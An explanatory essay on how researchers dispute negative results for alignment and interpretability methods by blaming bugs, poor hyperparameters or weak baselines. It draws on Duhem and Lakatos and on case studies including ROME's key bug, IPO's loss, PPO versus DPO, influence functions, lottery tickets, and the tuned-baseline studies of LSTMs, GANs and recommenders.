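# Blaming implementation, tuning or weak baselines when alignment and interpretability methods fail

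## What a failed result tests, and the three replies to it

Alignment researchers look for ways to make AI systems do what their builders and users intend. Interpretability researchers examine the numbers inside a model to try to work out how it produces its outputs. Both groups judge a new method mostly by running it on a task and comparing its score with that of a baseline, which is a simpler or older method for the same job. A result is negative if the new method does no better than the baseline or does not do what its inventors claimed.

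Negative results in alignment and interpretability rarely end an argument. Defenders of the method tend to answer that the code had a bug, that someone chose the settings badly, or that the comparison was unfair. Any of these replies can be true or an excuse, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which.

### Why no experiment tests a method alone

Early in the twentieth century, the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that a physicist who derives a prediction from a hypothesis always relies on other assumptions too. If the prediction fails, at least one member of the whole group is wrong, but the experiment doesn't identify which. In Duhem's example from optics, F. E. Neumann had assumed that polarized light vibrates parallel to its plane of polarization. O. Wiener worked out that, if so, a certain arrangement of beams should produce dark and light bands.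 No bands appeared, and Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that the average kinetic energy of the vibration measures the brightness of the light, and Henri Poincaré showed that one could keep Neumann's hypothesis by dropping that assumption. Philosophers call this problem holist underdetermination, the term used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*.

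A machine-learning experiment depends on at least as many things besides the method. It tests the method together with the code that implements it, the data, the settings, the measure of success and the baseline. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a 32-item checklist that runs from data quality through modelling decisions to metrics. It is meant for scientists who use machine learning as a tool rather than people who invent new methods, but much the same things can go wrong for both.

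Duhem compared a physicist with a failing theory to a doctor, who has to guess where an illness lies from symptoms of the whole body, unlike a watchmaker, who can take the watch apart. Machine-learning researchers are somewhere in between. They can rerun an experiment with one part swapped, and *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to doing research with AI agents, recommends making only one change per experiment. But the parts interact, so a change that should improve the result can make it worse.

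### Settings, seeds and data

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, in many small steps that reduce its errors on example data. A hyperparameter is a setting that the researcher chooses before training and that training does not change. A common example is the learning rate, which controls the size of each step. Training can become unstable if the learning rate is too large, and it makes little progress if the rate is too small. Tuning is the search for good hyperparameters, and a method's tuning budget is the number of trials, or the amount of compute, used in that search.

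A random seed is the number that starts the computer's random-number generator. It determines things like the parameters' starting values and the order of the training examples. Two runs that differ only in the seed can produce quite different results.

Researchers normally also divide their data into three sets. They train the model on a training set, compare hyperparameters on a validation set, and use the test set only for the final measurement. The separation matters because the best test score from a hundred settings is partly luck. *The worst of both worlds* (2022), a comparison of errors in psychology and machine learning, defines leakage as the use of information from the test data in training. Leakage makes a method look better than it is, so a flawed experiment can produce a false success as well as a false failure.

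### The methods under dispute

Most of the methods in these disputes work on a language model's activations, the lists of numbers that the model computes at each layer for each piece of text. A linear probe, about the simplest of these methods, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and uses the total to decide whether the text has some property, such as being true. Its weights are learned from examples that people have labelled with the right answer.

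A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It addresses an awkward fact about language models, which is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. The SAE rewrites the activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each direction will stand for one concept. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form. An encoder turns an activation vector z into a much longer vector h(z), most of whose entries are zero. Each entry is a latent. A decoder then rebuilds an approximation ẑ of the original vector from the few latents that are active. Training minimises the loss

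L(z) = ‖z − ẑ‖² + α‖h(z)‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second term penalizes the use of latents by adding up their absolute values, and the hyperparameter α sets the strength of the penalty. With a higher α, fewer latents fire and they are easier to interpret, but the reconstruction loses more information. A sparse autoencoder result for a given model is therefore specific to the α, dictionary size and layer used. The measure is also open to dispute because, as Shu and colleagues point out, nobody has a list of the true concepts to check the latents against.

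Steering means changing a model's output by altering its activations while it runs, such as by adding the direction that belongs to one latent. The strength of the steering is another setting. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the model's weights. People compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and further training adjusts the main model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. A disappointing result can originate in either the reward model or the main model.

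### "There was a bug"

An implementation fault is an error in code, data handling or set-up that makes an experiment test something other than the method as described. If the defender is right about the fault, the method has not failed, because the experiment did not test it.

Such faults can go unnoticed for a long time. Irpan (2018), then a researcher at Google Brain, recalled reimplementing a published algorithm for deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards. He expected it to take two or three weeks. It took six because of several software bugs, although he knew the tools and could ask the paper's first author questions. Reinforcement learning has since become a routine stage in training language models. *The Agentic Researcher* reports that AI agents often abandon an approach after a crash, mistaking a bug for a bad idea. In one case,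 an agent ran out of memory and concluded that the method did not scale. The code had been building a large, unnecessary matrix, and once that was removed, the method clearly beat its baseline.

Finding a bug does not establish that it caused the failure, so anyone who blames a bug still has to rerun the experiment without it. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* describes a replication that used a reward predictor to compare pairs of video clips, much like the reward model in RLHF. Both clips were supposed to be processed identically, but the replicator noticed late that dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, was switching off different parts for each clip. Correcting this broke training completely, even though the predictor's accuracy looked unchanged.

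### "The settings were poor"

The tuning complaint is that the code worked but the researcher ran the method with bad settings. History gives this complaint some support. Dotan and Milli (2019), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, recall that many researchers partly credit the revival of neural networks to a change in one hyperparameter, the mathematical function applied between layers. Anyone who had dismissed neural networks because of results with the older function would have been wrong. However, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) shows that two choices of settings for the training algorithm Adam lead to contradictory conclusions about whether other algorithms outperform it.

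Bad luck also belongs under this heading, because the researcher picks the random seed too. After fixing the bugs in his program, Irpan trained it ten times to balance a simulated pendulum, a very easy task, using identical hyperparameters and different seeds. Seven runs worked and three failed. He wrote that when a reinforcement-learning program does no better than chance, he cannot tell whether the cause is a bug, the hyperparameters or luck.

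Bad luck is easy to rule out by running more seeds. If a sound method fails in 30% of runs, one failed run means little, but three independent failures in a row have a probability of 0.3³, under 3%, and five in a row about 0.2%. More seeds don't rule out poor hyperparameters, which can spoil every run. Five hyperparameters with ten plausible values each allow 100,000 combinations, so a defender of the method can almost always point to one that nobody has tried.

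### "The comparison was unfair"

People on opposite sides of a dispute make this complaint and mean different things by it. In an invented example, a team reports that a probe built on SAE latents detects false statements with 85% accuracy, against 80% for a linear probe. A critic finds that the team ran the linear probe once, at default settings. The critic tries forty settings, picks the best on validation data and gets 87% on the test set. The critic concludes that the SAE probe had beaten a weak baseline. The team replies that the critic's comparison is the unfair one, because the linear probe has now had forty attempts to the SAE probe's one, along with ten thousand labelled examples.

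Every number in the story may be correct. Both sides appeal to the rule that each method should get equal care, and anyone who applies it to the first comparison can hardly reject it for the second. If the critic is right, the five-point gain is no longer supported, though the SAE probe may still be useful for some other reason. If the team is right, the critic's result is inconclusive, but the gain is still unsupported. People also dispute how much the size of the search can change a ranking, and actual comparisons of SAE probes with linear probes have drawn the same complaints.

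Baseline scores are less reliable than they look in a table of results. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) noted in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* that published results for the same baseline algorithms varied widely. According to Irpan, they also found that different implementations of the same algorithm perform differently on the same task with the same hyperparameters. An author who copies a baseline score from an earlier paper may not realize that it depends on that paper's code and settings.

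The complaint about labelled data is harder to resolve than the one about tuning, because equal treatment may not be what anyone wants. A linear probe needs labels. Testing it with ten thousand labelled examples is fair if the detector's users would have that many, but irrelevant to them if they would have only twenty. Dotan and Milli observe more generally that one kind of model can win when data are scarce and another when data are plentiful, so the choice of testing conditions favours one kind over the other. The parties have to say what the method is for before they can agree on a fair test.

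### What separates a repair from an excuse

A repair is a change that a defender says would make a failed method work. Bugs cause many failures, so it would be foolish to reject every repair, but if we accepted them all, no failed result could count against any method. The philosopher Imre Lakatos illustrated this danger with an imaginary astronomer who finds a planet off the course predicted by Newton's theory. Rather than question the theory, the astronomer blames an unseen second planet, then a dust cloud that hides the second planet, then a magnetic field that disturbed the satellite sent to find the cloud.

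Lakatos's test comes from his 1970 essay *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*. It applies to a series of theories, each of which patches the one before to deal with an awkward result. The series is progressive if each new version predicts something unexpected and at least some of those predictions turn out right. Otherwise it is degenerating. In the disputes here, a reply is progressive if it leads to new testable results that hold up, and degenerating if it only protects the idea. The astronomer's excuses were all testable, but none of their predictions came true, so the series was degenerating.

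The test needs some adapting. Dotan and Milli compare both tuning and complaints about too little data or compute to the patches Lakatos had in mind, but they add that a type of model is not a theory and does not straightforwardly consist of hypotheses. To get a prediction from a sparse autoencoder, someone has to attach a claim to it, such as that its latents make better detectors than linear probes when labels are few. The test also sets no deadline for giving up on a programme. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) stresses that his verdicts are matters of degree and that a degenerating programme can recover.

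Suppose an SAE probe loses to a linear probe, and its defender says the learning rate was too high. Lakatos's test would require the defender to name a better rate, or a narrow range, before the rerun, and to choose within that range using only validation data. The diagnosis should also be testable on evidence other than the disputed score. If the rate was too high, the records of the failed run should show a loss that fluctuates or settles too high, and a lower rate should reduce the loss. The same correction should also help with new seeds and on a second language model that wasn't used to make the diagnosis.

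A better score for the SAE probe would not be enough. Lakatos counts a prediction as novel only if it does not also follow from rival views, and everybody expects tuning to raise the score of almost any method. The defender, unlike the critic, predicts that the SAE probe at the better learning rate will beat a linear probe tuned just as thoroughly.

If the method loses again, its defender may blame the value of α, and then the size of the dictionary. Lakatos described a way to test the assumption that nothing else interfered with an experiment, by naming the factors that might have and testing them one at a time. Each factor that turns out not to matter makes it more reasonable to blame the method, although some setting will always remain untried.

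## The case that the method was never properly run

New methods often work only within a narrow range of settings, and nobody knows the range at first. The inventor believes in the method and keeps trying settings, while a sceptic who gets the negative result they expected has much less reason to try a tenth learning rate, so a good method can fail its first few outside tests.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without the separate reward model that RLHF needs. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert recalls that DPO came out in May 2023 but caught on only after people had worked out the right data and hyperparameters, in particular "surprisingly low learning rates". The first popular model trained with it, Zephyr-β, followed in October 2023, and Meta later used it for Llama 3 Instruct.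 Someone who tried DPO in the summer of 2023 at an ordinary learning rate could have honestly reported a negative result for a method that large companies were soon using.

This argument can be made equally well for a bad method. It is persuasive only if some failures were caused by faults in how the method was run, so the rest of the case depends on specific disputes in which somebody looked for the cause.

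### ROME and the wrong key

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, changes a single fact in a language model without retraining it. It treats one layer of the model as a lookup table. A vector called the key represents the subject of the fact, and the layer's weight matrix W turns the key into another vector, the value, which carries what the model has learned about that subject. ROME finds a new value v that makes the model output the new fact, then adds an update matrix Δ to W so that the same key produces v.

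Early in 2024, Yang, Sun and colleagues reported in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* that a single edit could destroy a model. When they edited GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to add the fact that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter, it produced gibberish. They also tested edits from COUNTERFACT, a standard set of invented facts, making each edit to a fresh copy of the model. Each of the three models they tried collapsed after some of these edits. The usual scores could miss a collapse. After an edit that changed the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft, GPT-2-XL got 55% on a test of physical common sense, where guessing gets about 50%, but it still had a perfect score for locality, the check that an edit leaves unrelated facts alone.

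Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, first searched the mathematics of the method for a reason why some updates were so large. They found none, so they turned to the code. The published method uses an averaged key, called a here, which is the mean of the keys for the prompt with various random snippets of text attached. Averaging should help the edit to hold in many contexts. The update is

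Δ = (v − Wa) aᵀC⁻¹ / (aᵀC⁻¹a)

where C is a fixed matrix that summarizes the keys of many other texts. The released code computed a different formula. In two places it used b, the key for the bare prompt with no added text:

Δ = (v − Wb) aᵀC⁻¹ / (aᵀC⁻¹b)

This causes the damage through the denominator. The number aᵀC⁻¹a is positive for any nonzero key, but aᵀC⁻¹b can be close to zero if a and b are different enough, and dividing by almost zero makes the update enormous. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) independently found the same fault in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*. In GPT-2-XL, they measured an average denominator of 0.04 for the edits that caused a collapse and 9.60 for ordinary edits.

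They also worked out why only edits to certain facts were harmful. Nearly all the harmful edits to GPT-2-XL and GPT-J had a one-word subject at the start of the prompt. These models represent the first word of a text quite differently from later words. Text placed in front of the subject moves it out of first position, so for these facts the averaged key and the bare key are far apart.

The fault escaped notice because the standard test of an edit uses the bare prompt, where the edit looks perfect. With the formula in the code, multiplying the edited weights by b gives Wb + (v − Wb), which is exactly v. In 5,000 separate edits to GPT-J, Gupta and colleagues measured a success rate of 99.92% with the original code and 99.74% with their repaired version.

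They wrote two repairs. One, r-ROME, uses the averaged key everywhere, as the published equation does, and p-ROME uses the bare key everywhere. The difference appeared when they made the 5,000 edits one after another to the same copy of GPT-J:

| Version | Key in the update | New fact preferred to old (%) | Same, for paraphrases (%) | Related facts left alone (%) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
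| Original code | mixed | 62.43 | 59.12 | 52.05 | 57.53 |
| r-ROME | averaged | 97.92 | 96.23 | 59.52 | 80.20 |
| p-ROME | bare | 99.94 | 94.05 | 52.57 | 75.64 |

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the other three. The p-ROME result makes the diagnosis much more convincing. If the averaged key had simply been the better choice, only r-ROME should have improved. But r-ROME and p-ROME, which each use one kind of key throughout, both beat the version that mixes the two, which suggests that the inconsistency caused the problem.

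The second team, Yang and colleagues, got similar results when they replaced every bare key with an averaged one. They measured perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts ordinary text. For the edits that had badly damaged GPT-2-XL, the worst perplexity fell from 26,084.66 to 70.71, against 68.77 for the unedited model. But only 5.19% of those edits now took effect, because the repaired formula attaches the new value to the averaged key, while the test prompts still produced the bare one. When the team also put random text in front of the test prompts, the success rate rose to 100%, although only 16.88% of paraphrased prompts worked. Adding this text changes the test rather than the method, and anyone using the edited model would have to add the same sort of text to their own questions.

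### What the repair left broken

Gupta and colleagues wrote that a model edited with r-ROME still degrades as edits accumulate, and they called this an inherent limitation of ROME. Later work has supported this, and some of it found worse degradation than their table suggests.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, used the repaired ROME code on three newer models and made 1,000 edits in a row, each meant to correct the answer to a question the model had got wrong. They then asked the questions in the ordinary way and let the model write its own answers. About 0.1% of the answers were right on each model. Part of the gap between this and the 97.92% in the table comes from the measure, since Gupta and colleagues counted an edit as a success if the new fact was merely more probable than the old one. But the measure can't explain all of it, because repaired ROME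 scored only 3% to 11% even under the field's customary lenient scoring, which feeds the model the correct answer word by word as it goes. A fine-tuning method called FT-M scored over 92% under that lenient scoring and averaged 40.5% when the model wrote its own answers.

Some of the original group then looked for other causes. In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) found that these methods overfit. An unedited GPT-2-XL gives its known facts an average probability of 0.39, whereas it gives facts inserted by a batched version of ROME 0.98. They also found that the edited weights keep growing, reaching more than ten times their original size after long use of MEMIT, a successor to ROME for bulk editing. Their method stops each edit earlier and limits the growth, and they report 10,000 edits with no loss of general ability.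 But they inserted the facts in batches of 100, so the weights changed only 100 times, which is an easier test than 1,000 separate updates.

The complaint about the code was correct and explained the sudden collapses, but the wider problem of keeping a model up to date by editing its facts one at a time remains open. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) finds that AlphaEdit, a method designed for long runs of edits, lasts longer than its rivals but eventually collapses too. *FedAlphaEdit* (October 2026) still describes gradual damage from repeated editing as a recurring finding.

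The corrected code also took time to reach other people's experiments. Many researchers run ROME through a shared toolkit called EasyEdit, and Akshat Gupta asked its maintainers to adopt the new code in a request titled *Incorporating Corrected Implementation of ROME in EasyEdit*. They agreed, but said they would do it after a conference deadline. In November 2024 the EasyEdit team announced that they had revised a table in their own survey of editing methods, partly because they had fixed bugs related to ROME and MEMIT.

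Results from before and after such a fix are easy to confuse. Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, ran ROME through EasyEdit, and it lost everything within 25 consecutive edits on both GPT-2-XL and GPT-J. A collapse that early looks a lot like the old fault, so it counts against the method only if the run used the repaired code.

### IPO and the missing average

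In January 2024 Hugging Face, which hosts open models and maintains a training library, TRL, published a comparison of three ways to train on human preferences: DPO, identity preference optimization (IPO) and Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO). IPO, a DeepMind team's variant of DPO meant to overfit less, appeared to perform poorly.

Both DPO and IPO work with a margin m. Take the log-probability that the model gives to the preferred answer and subtract what it was before training. Do the same for the rejected answer. The margin is the first difference minus the second, so it measures how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer. The DPO loss, −log σ(βm), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, keeps falling as m grows. The IPO loss has a target instead:

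(m − 1/(2β))²

The hyperparameter β sets the target. With β = 0.1, training pushes the margin towards 5 and pulls it back if it overshoots.

The fault was in how TRL computed m. A language model produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and TRL summed the log-probabilities of all the tokens. Hugging Face consulted IPO's inventors and learned that the library should have averaged them. Suppose that training shifts every token by 0.05 in favour of the preferred answer. Summing gives a pair of 20-token answers a margin of 1, short of the target of 5, and a pair of 400-token answers a margin of 20, four times the target. Averaging gives both pairs a margin of 0.05.

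Hugging Face had trained two 7-billion-parameter models with each loss at ten values of β, from 0.01 to 0.9. This search was more careful than in many comparisons, but it did not expose the fault. If both answers in every pair had n tokens, the summed loss would equal the averaged loss with β multiplied by n, apart from a constant factor. At 200 tokens, searching from 0.01 to 0.9 was therefore equivalent to searching from 2 to 180 with the averaged loss. Matching an averaged β of 0.1 would have required a β of 0.0005. Real answers vary in length, so no single β would have fully corrected the error.

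After Hugging Face corrected the loss and reran the experiments, IPO performed as well as DPO and better than KTO when all three used preference pairs. The fix seems to have taken a while to reach ordinary users. Argilla's tutorial series *RLHF and alternatives* warned readers that "due to a discrepancy" they needed the development version of TRL to use IPO.

This fault is less clear-cut than the one in ROME, where anyone who compared the code with the published equation could see that they didn't match. The log-probability of a whole answer is by definition the sum over its tokens, so a competent programmer could have read the IPO formula and written the sum. Hugging Face needed the inventors to tell them what the method was. A critic might reasonably ask whether the change repaired the implementation or filled in a missing part of the method. Either way, the original ranking was weak evidence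 about IPO as its inventors understood it.

### PPO against DPO

In the argument over DPO and RLHF, defenders of RLHF, the older method, were the ones who complained of poor implementation. RLHF's reinforcement-learning step usually ran on proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts the main model in small steps. Lambert's *Lecture 6* lists DPO's attraction as needing no separate reward model and no reinforcement-learning loop. DPO's inventors reported in 2023 that it did at least as well as PPO. Supporters of PPO suspected that it was badly run in such comparisons.

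*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu et al., 2024) makes this case for PPO and also raises a theoretical objection to DPO. In its example, a model has three possible outputs. The preference data only rank the first above the second, and the model never produces the third before training. DPO's loss depends on the margin between the first and second outputs, and it approaches zero as the probability of the second does. The loss puts no direct limit on the third, so a model that produces the first output 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time minimizes it. PPO would not arrive at that model, because it penalizes departures from the original model, which never produced the third output. The example proves that DPO can fail in this way, but not how often it does so in a real language model, where no output has a probability of exactly zero.

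In 2024, Xu and colleagues reported that PPO improved with large batches, rescaling of the reward signal within each batch, and a reference model that slowly follows the one in training. With these changes, PPO beat DPO on all their benchmarks. That same year, Huang and colleagues listed more than twenty implementation details and used them to reproduce OpenAI's early results on training models to summarize Reddit posts. Ivison and colleagues compared PPO and DPO on the same data, also in 2024. PPO did better by up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general tasks, while better preference data improved some measures by up to 8%.

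The defenders of PPO were right that a well-run PPO does better than the early comparisons implied. But the gain in Ivison and colleagues' comparison is small, and the care it takes to get PPO working is a property of the method. Lambert says in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the most important effect of DPO was to make such training easier to experiment with, because DPO needs less computing power and is easier to get working. A small team that can make only three attempts may be better off with a method that works on the second than with one that wins after fifty, though a large laboratory would prefer the latter.

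The contest between PPO and DPO matters less than it did, though no single test settled it, because much of the recent reinforcement learning uses other algorithms and automatically checkable rewards. In his lecture, Lambert recalls DPO methods as the exciting thing to work on in 2024, reinforcement learning in 2025 and tool use in 2026.

### Influence functions and the question of what to test

An influence function estimates how much one training example contributed to a model's prediction. The obvious way to find out is to remove the example, train again and see what changes, but that means a full training run for every example. Influence functions replace the retraining with a calculation. If a model has n training examples, removing the example z should change the loss on a test case t by about

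(1/n) ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) and ∇L(t) are the gradients of the loss, the directions in which small changes to the weights would raise it fastest. H describes how the average training loss over the n examples curves around the final weights. The formula is a good approximation if the loss has a single lowest point and training has reached it, but a deep network's loss does not have a single lowest point.

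*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu et al., 2020) tested influence estimates on datasets ranging from Iris, a classic table of flower measurements, to ImageNet, a large image collection. The estimates were fairly accurate for small, shallow networks, but often wrong for very deep ones such as ResNet-50 and highly imprecise on ImageNet. Their accuracy depended heavily on the network's depth and width, the choice of test point, and the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

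The replies questioned how influence functions had been tested and did not report a bug. Bae and colleagues argued in 2022 that the critics had compared the estimates with the answer to a different question. Retraining a deep network from scratch produces a new set of weights, and much of the difference between the two runs has nothing to do with the missing example. They split the discrepancy into five parts, including the effect of starting again from fresh weights and the effect of stopping before training has converged. They found that influence functions give a good approximation of how the trained network would change if you adjusted the importance of one example while keeping the weights and predictions close to their current values. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues began with models simple enough to meet the formula's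 assumptions, confirmed that it worked there, and then moved to deeper ones. They concluded that the procedures for checking influence functions might be causing some of the apparent fragility.

Bae and colleagues defend influence functions by narrowing what they are meant to estimate to a local quantity. Other people can compute that quantity and check the estimates against it, as researchers at Anthropic did in 2023 when they extended influence functions to language models of up to 52 billion parameters. But someone who wants to know whether a model would still make a false claim if a certain document had never been in its training data is asking the retraining question. Bae and colleagues explain why influence functions answer that question badly in deep networks, but they don't fix the problem.

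Later results have not resolved the practical worry. Li and colleagues reported in 2024 that influence functions performed poorly on several tasks with large language models. They blamed errors in approximating H⁻¹, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged, and the more basic problem that changes in a model's weights are a poor guide to changes in its behaviour. In 2025 Ilyas and Engstrom wrote that existing estimates for large networks were still often only weakly correlated with the true effect of removing data. Their method, MAGIC, produces much more accurate estimates by differentiating through the whole training run. It was designed to answer the question that Basu and colleagues had used as their test, which suggests that the test was demanding but not meaningless.

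### Lottery tickets and the later starting point

Frankle and Carbin's 2019 lottery ticket hypothesis is that a large neural network contains a much smaller one that could have learned the task alone. To find it, they trained the network, deleted the smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their values from before training, and repeated the cycle. When trained, the small network, or winning ticket, matched the full network's accuracy. It did worse with new random starting values, so the original values seemed to matter.

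Liu and colleagues challenged this the same year. In their experiments, the original starting values helped at a small learning rate. At the larger rate that people normally used for these networks, which gave better accuracy overall, they helped no more than fresh random values. On this account, the discovery depended on an unusually low learning rate, so in this case the critics were the ones who objected to the hyperparameters.

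Frankle and colleagues accepted much of the evidence. *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) confirms that resetting the weights to their initial values yields no winning tickets for two deeper image networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-19, unless one lowers the learning rate or raises it gradually at the start. The team proposed rewinding the surviving weights to their values a little way into training instead. With rewinding to step 500 for ResNet-18 and step 100 for VGG-19, the small networks were more accurate than the full ones, with no change to the usual hyperparameters.

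This change meant giving up part of the original claim. The hope had been to find a small, trainable network before any training had taken place, but the best time to cut the network down now came slightly later, at least for deeper networks. *Considering Layerwise Importance in the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2023) calls the new procedure Lottery Ticket Rewinding and keeps the old name for resetting to the start of training.

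Rewinding was more than a convenient exception. It came with a measurable explanation and was also used in other domains, which Lakatos would have called progressive. *Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets* (2021) attributes its success to small networks becoming stable early in training, meaning that the random order of the training data no longer changes much where they end up. *Playing the lottery with rewards and multiple languages* (2019) uses rewinding throughout its search for tickets in reinforcement learning and language tasks. Rewinding has limited use today, since people who shrink large language models mostly start from the fully trained weights.

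### The replies that nobody remembers

The best of these replies give a specific cause and a change that other people can test. A sceptic can replace one key with the other in ROME, average the IPO loss, or rewind a network to step 500, and check the result. "It needs more tuning" doesn't specify a comparable test. The most clearly successful replies also explain why the method failed in some cases and not others. In ROME, the mismatched keys explain why editing some facts broke GPT-J while editing many others did not.

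The history gives less support to the idea that critics don't look hard enough. Gupta was among the first to report the disabling edits, and he and his colleagues then found the bug. Yang and colleagues also documented the collapse and then diagnosed it. Both groups did the repair work after reporting the failure, apparently because such a sudden failure was interesting in its own right. Duller failures, where a method is a few points worse than its baseline, probably attract less of this attention.

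The obvious objection is that these cases are famous because the replies succeeded. If only one excuse in twenty is correct, a field that produces hundreds of failed experiments will still have plenty of correct ones. The cases show that a defender can be right, but not how often, because nobody has counted the times when someone blamed the code, reran the experiment and got the same bad result. A researcher who asks for a sparse autoencoder to be retrained before anyone writes it off can fairly cite ROME, but that precedent doesn't make retraining likely to change the result.

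The missing cases could also support the opposite conclusion, since faults that nobody looks for go unrecorded. Singh found an easily missed one in EasyEdit. With a certain option switched off, the toolkit restores the original weights before it returns, so anyone who then tests the model is scoring the unedited version, and the method would appear to have no effect.

Most complaints of this kind probably go untested, like the one in *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements in language models. The study tried an editing method called MEND but left it out after "unexpected performance issues". A footnote says the likely cause was an implementation error in the library, EasyEdit, but reports no test of this. Yang and colleagues (2025) give some reason to doubt that explanation. They also ran MEND through EasyEdit, and more than 94% of single edits to a Llama 2 model succeeded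 on the conventional scoring. The two studies used different models and perhaps different versions of EasyEdit, so the library may still have been at fault. Rerunning MEND on *CounterMoral*'s model with independent code would be a way to find out.

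## The case that tuned baselines remove the claimed gains

A bug or a poor learning rate can weaken a baseline as easily as a new method, and a weakened baseline makes the new method's gain look larger than it is. Since about 2017, critics in several branches of machine learning have retested published improvements after tuning the older method about as carefully as the new one, and have often found that very little of the gain remained.

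### Old and new language models

In 2017 most language models were recurrent networks, which process text one word or character at a time and keep a running summary. The usual design was long short-term memory (LSTM), which dates from 1997. Two newer designs had better published scores. One was the recurrent highway network (RHN), which processes each word in several steps. The other was NAS, which a search program had picked from thousands of candidates.

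Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, used the same automatic tuner for all three designs. It adjusted six or seven hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and the amount of dropout in different parts of the network. Tuning one of the LSTMs took about 1,500 trials. The table shows perplexity (lower is better) for models with 24 to 28 million parameters on Penn Treebank, a small standard text dataset.

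| Design | Best earlier result | After tuning | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 10.7 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 | 3.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 | 4.3 |

The LSTM improved the most, moving from last place to first. Melis and colleagues estimated that a difference of 1.0 is large enough to trust. By that standard the LSTM clearly beat the RHN, but its lead over NAS is thin. Of the one-, two- and four-layer LSTMs they tried, only the four-layer version beat NAS by more than 1.0. Melis and colleagues thought the RHN gained less because its inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly, which they called "nearly unavoidable during model development".

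Their results on a second collection, Wikitext-2, show how much reusing settings can worsen a model's score. Earlier researchers had reused the settings they found on Penn Treebank. When Melis and colleagues did the same with a one-layer LSTM, it scored 76.3 (lower is better), compared with 65.9 when they tuned it on Wikitext-2. The tuned RHN scored 75.6 and the tuned NAS 69.8. Someone who tuned the two new designs but reused the LSTM's old settings would therefore have ranked the LSTM last, although it did best when all three were tuned.

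A separate team reached much the same conclusion in *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017), where an ordinary LSTM beat the newer designs on both datasets. Neither comparison included the transformer, which also appeared in 2017 and did replace the LSTM in language modelling.

### Seven kinds of GAN

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains one network to produce images and a second, opposing network to tell them from real ones. By 2017 researchers had proposed many variants, most of which changed the loss function. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared seven, including two from the original 2014 paper. The team tried 100 random settings for each variant on each of four image collections, then retrained with the best setting 50 times, using different seeds. Repeating the experiments would take nearly seven years on a single graphics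 processor of the time.

They scored the images by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images, so a lower score is better. They found no evidence that any variant consistently beat the non-saturating GAN, one of the two original versions, and concluded that a bigger tuning budget could account for many claimed improvements.

The paper's own results are a little more favorable to the newer variants than this conclusion suggests. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the variant WGAN-GP averaged 30.0 against 55.0 for the non-saturating GAN. That is a large difference, even though both were tuned with searches of equal size, but WGAN-GP was much worse on handwritten digits, at 20.3 against 6.8. A related variant, WGAN, had a lower average than the non-saturating GAN on all four collections, though its lead on the digits was only 0.1,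 well within the variation between seeds. Somebody choosing a GAN in 2017 could reasonably have started with WGAN.

Random seeds were an even bigger problem for GANs that generate text. In *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation* (2018), each model also got 100 trials, and the best result usually came from a lucky seed. The researchers therefore retrained each winning configuration seven times and reported the mean and spread. Diffusion models have since replaced GANs for most image generation, so the ranking of GAN variants is now mainly of historical interest.

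### Recommender systems

A recommender system predicts which films, songs or papers a user will choose, based on what that user and others chose before. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, searched the proceedings of four leading conferences from 2015 to 2018 for neural networks that produce ranked lists of recommendations. They found 18 papers and could reproduce the results of seven. They ran those seven methods with the settings reported in the original papers and compared them with several simple baselines, each tuned with 35 trials. Most of these baselines recommend items similar to a user's earlier choices or popular with similar users.

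Six of the seven neural methods often lost to the simple ones. One of them, Collaborative Memory Networks, had to guess an item hidden from a user's history in the Epinions dataset. The hidden item was among its top five suggestions 42% of the time. Recommending the five most popular items to everybody would have succeeded 54% of the time, but the original paper hadn't included that comparison.

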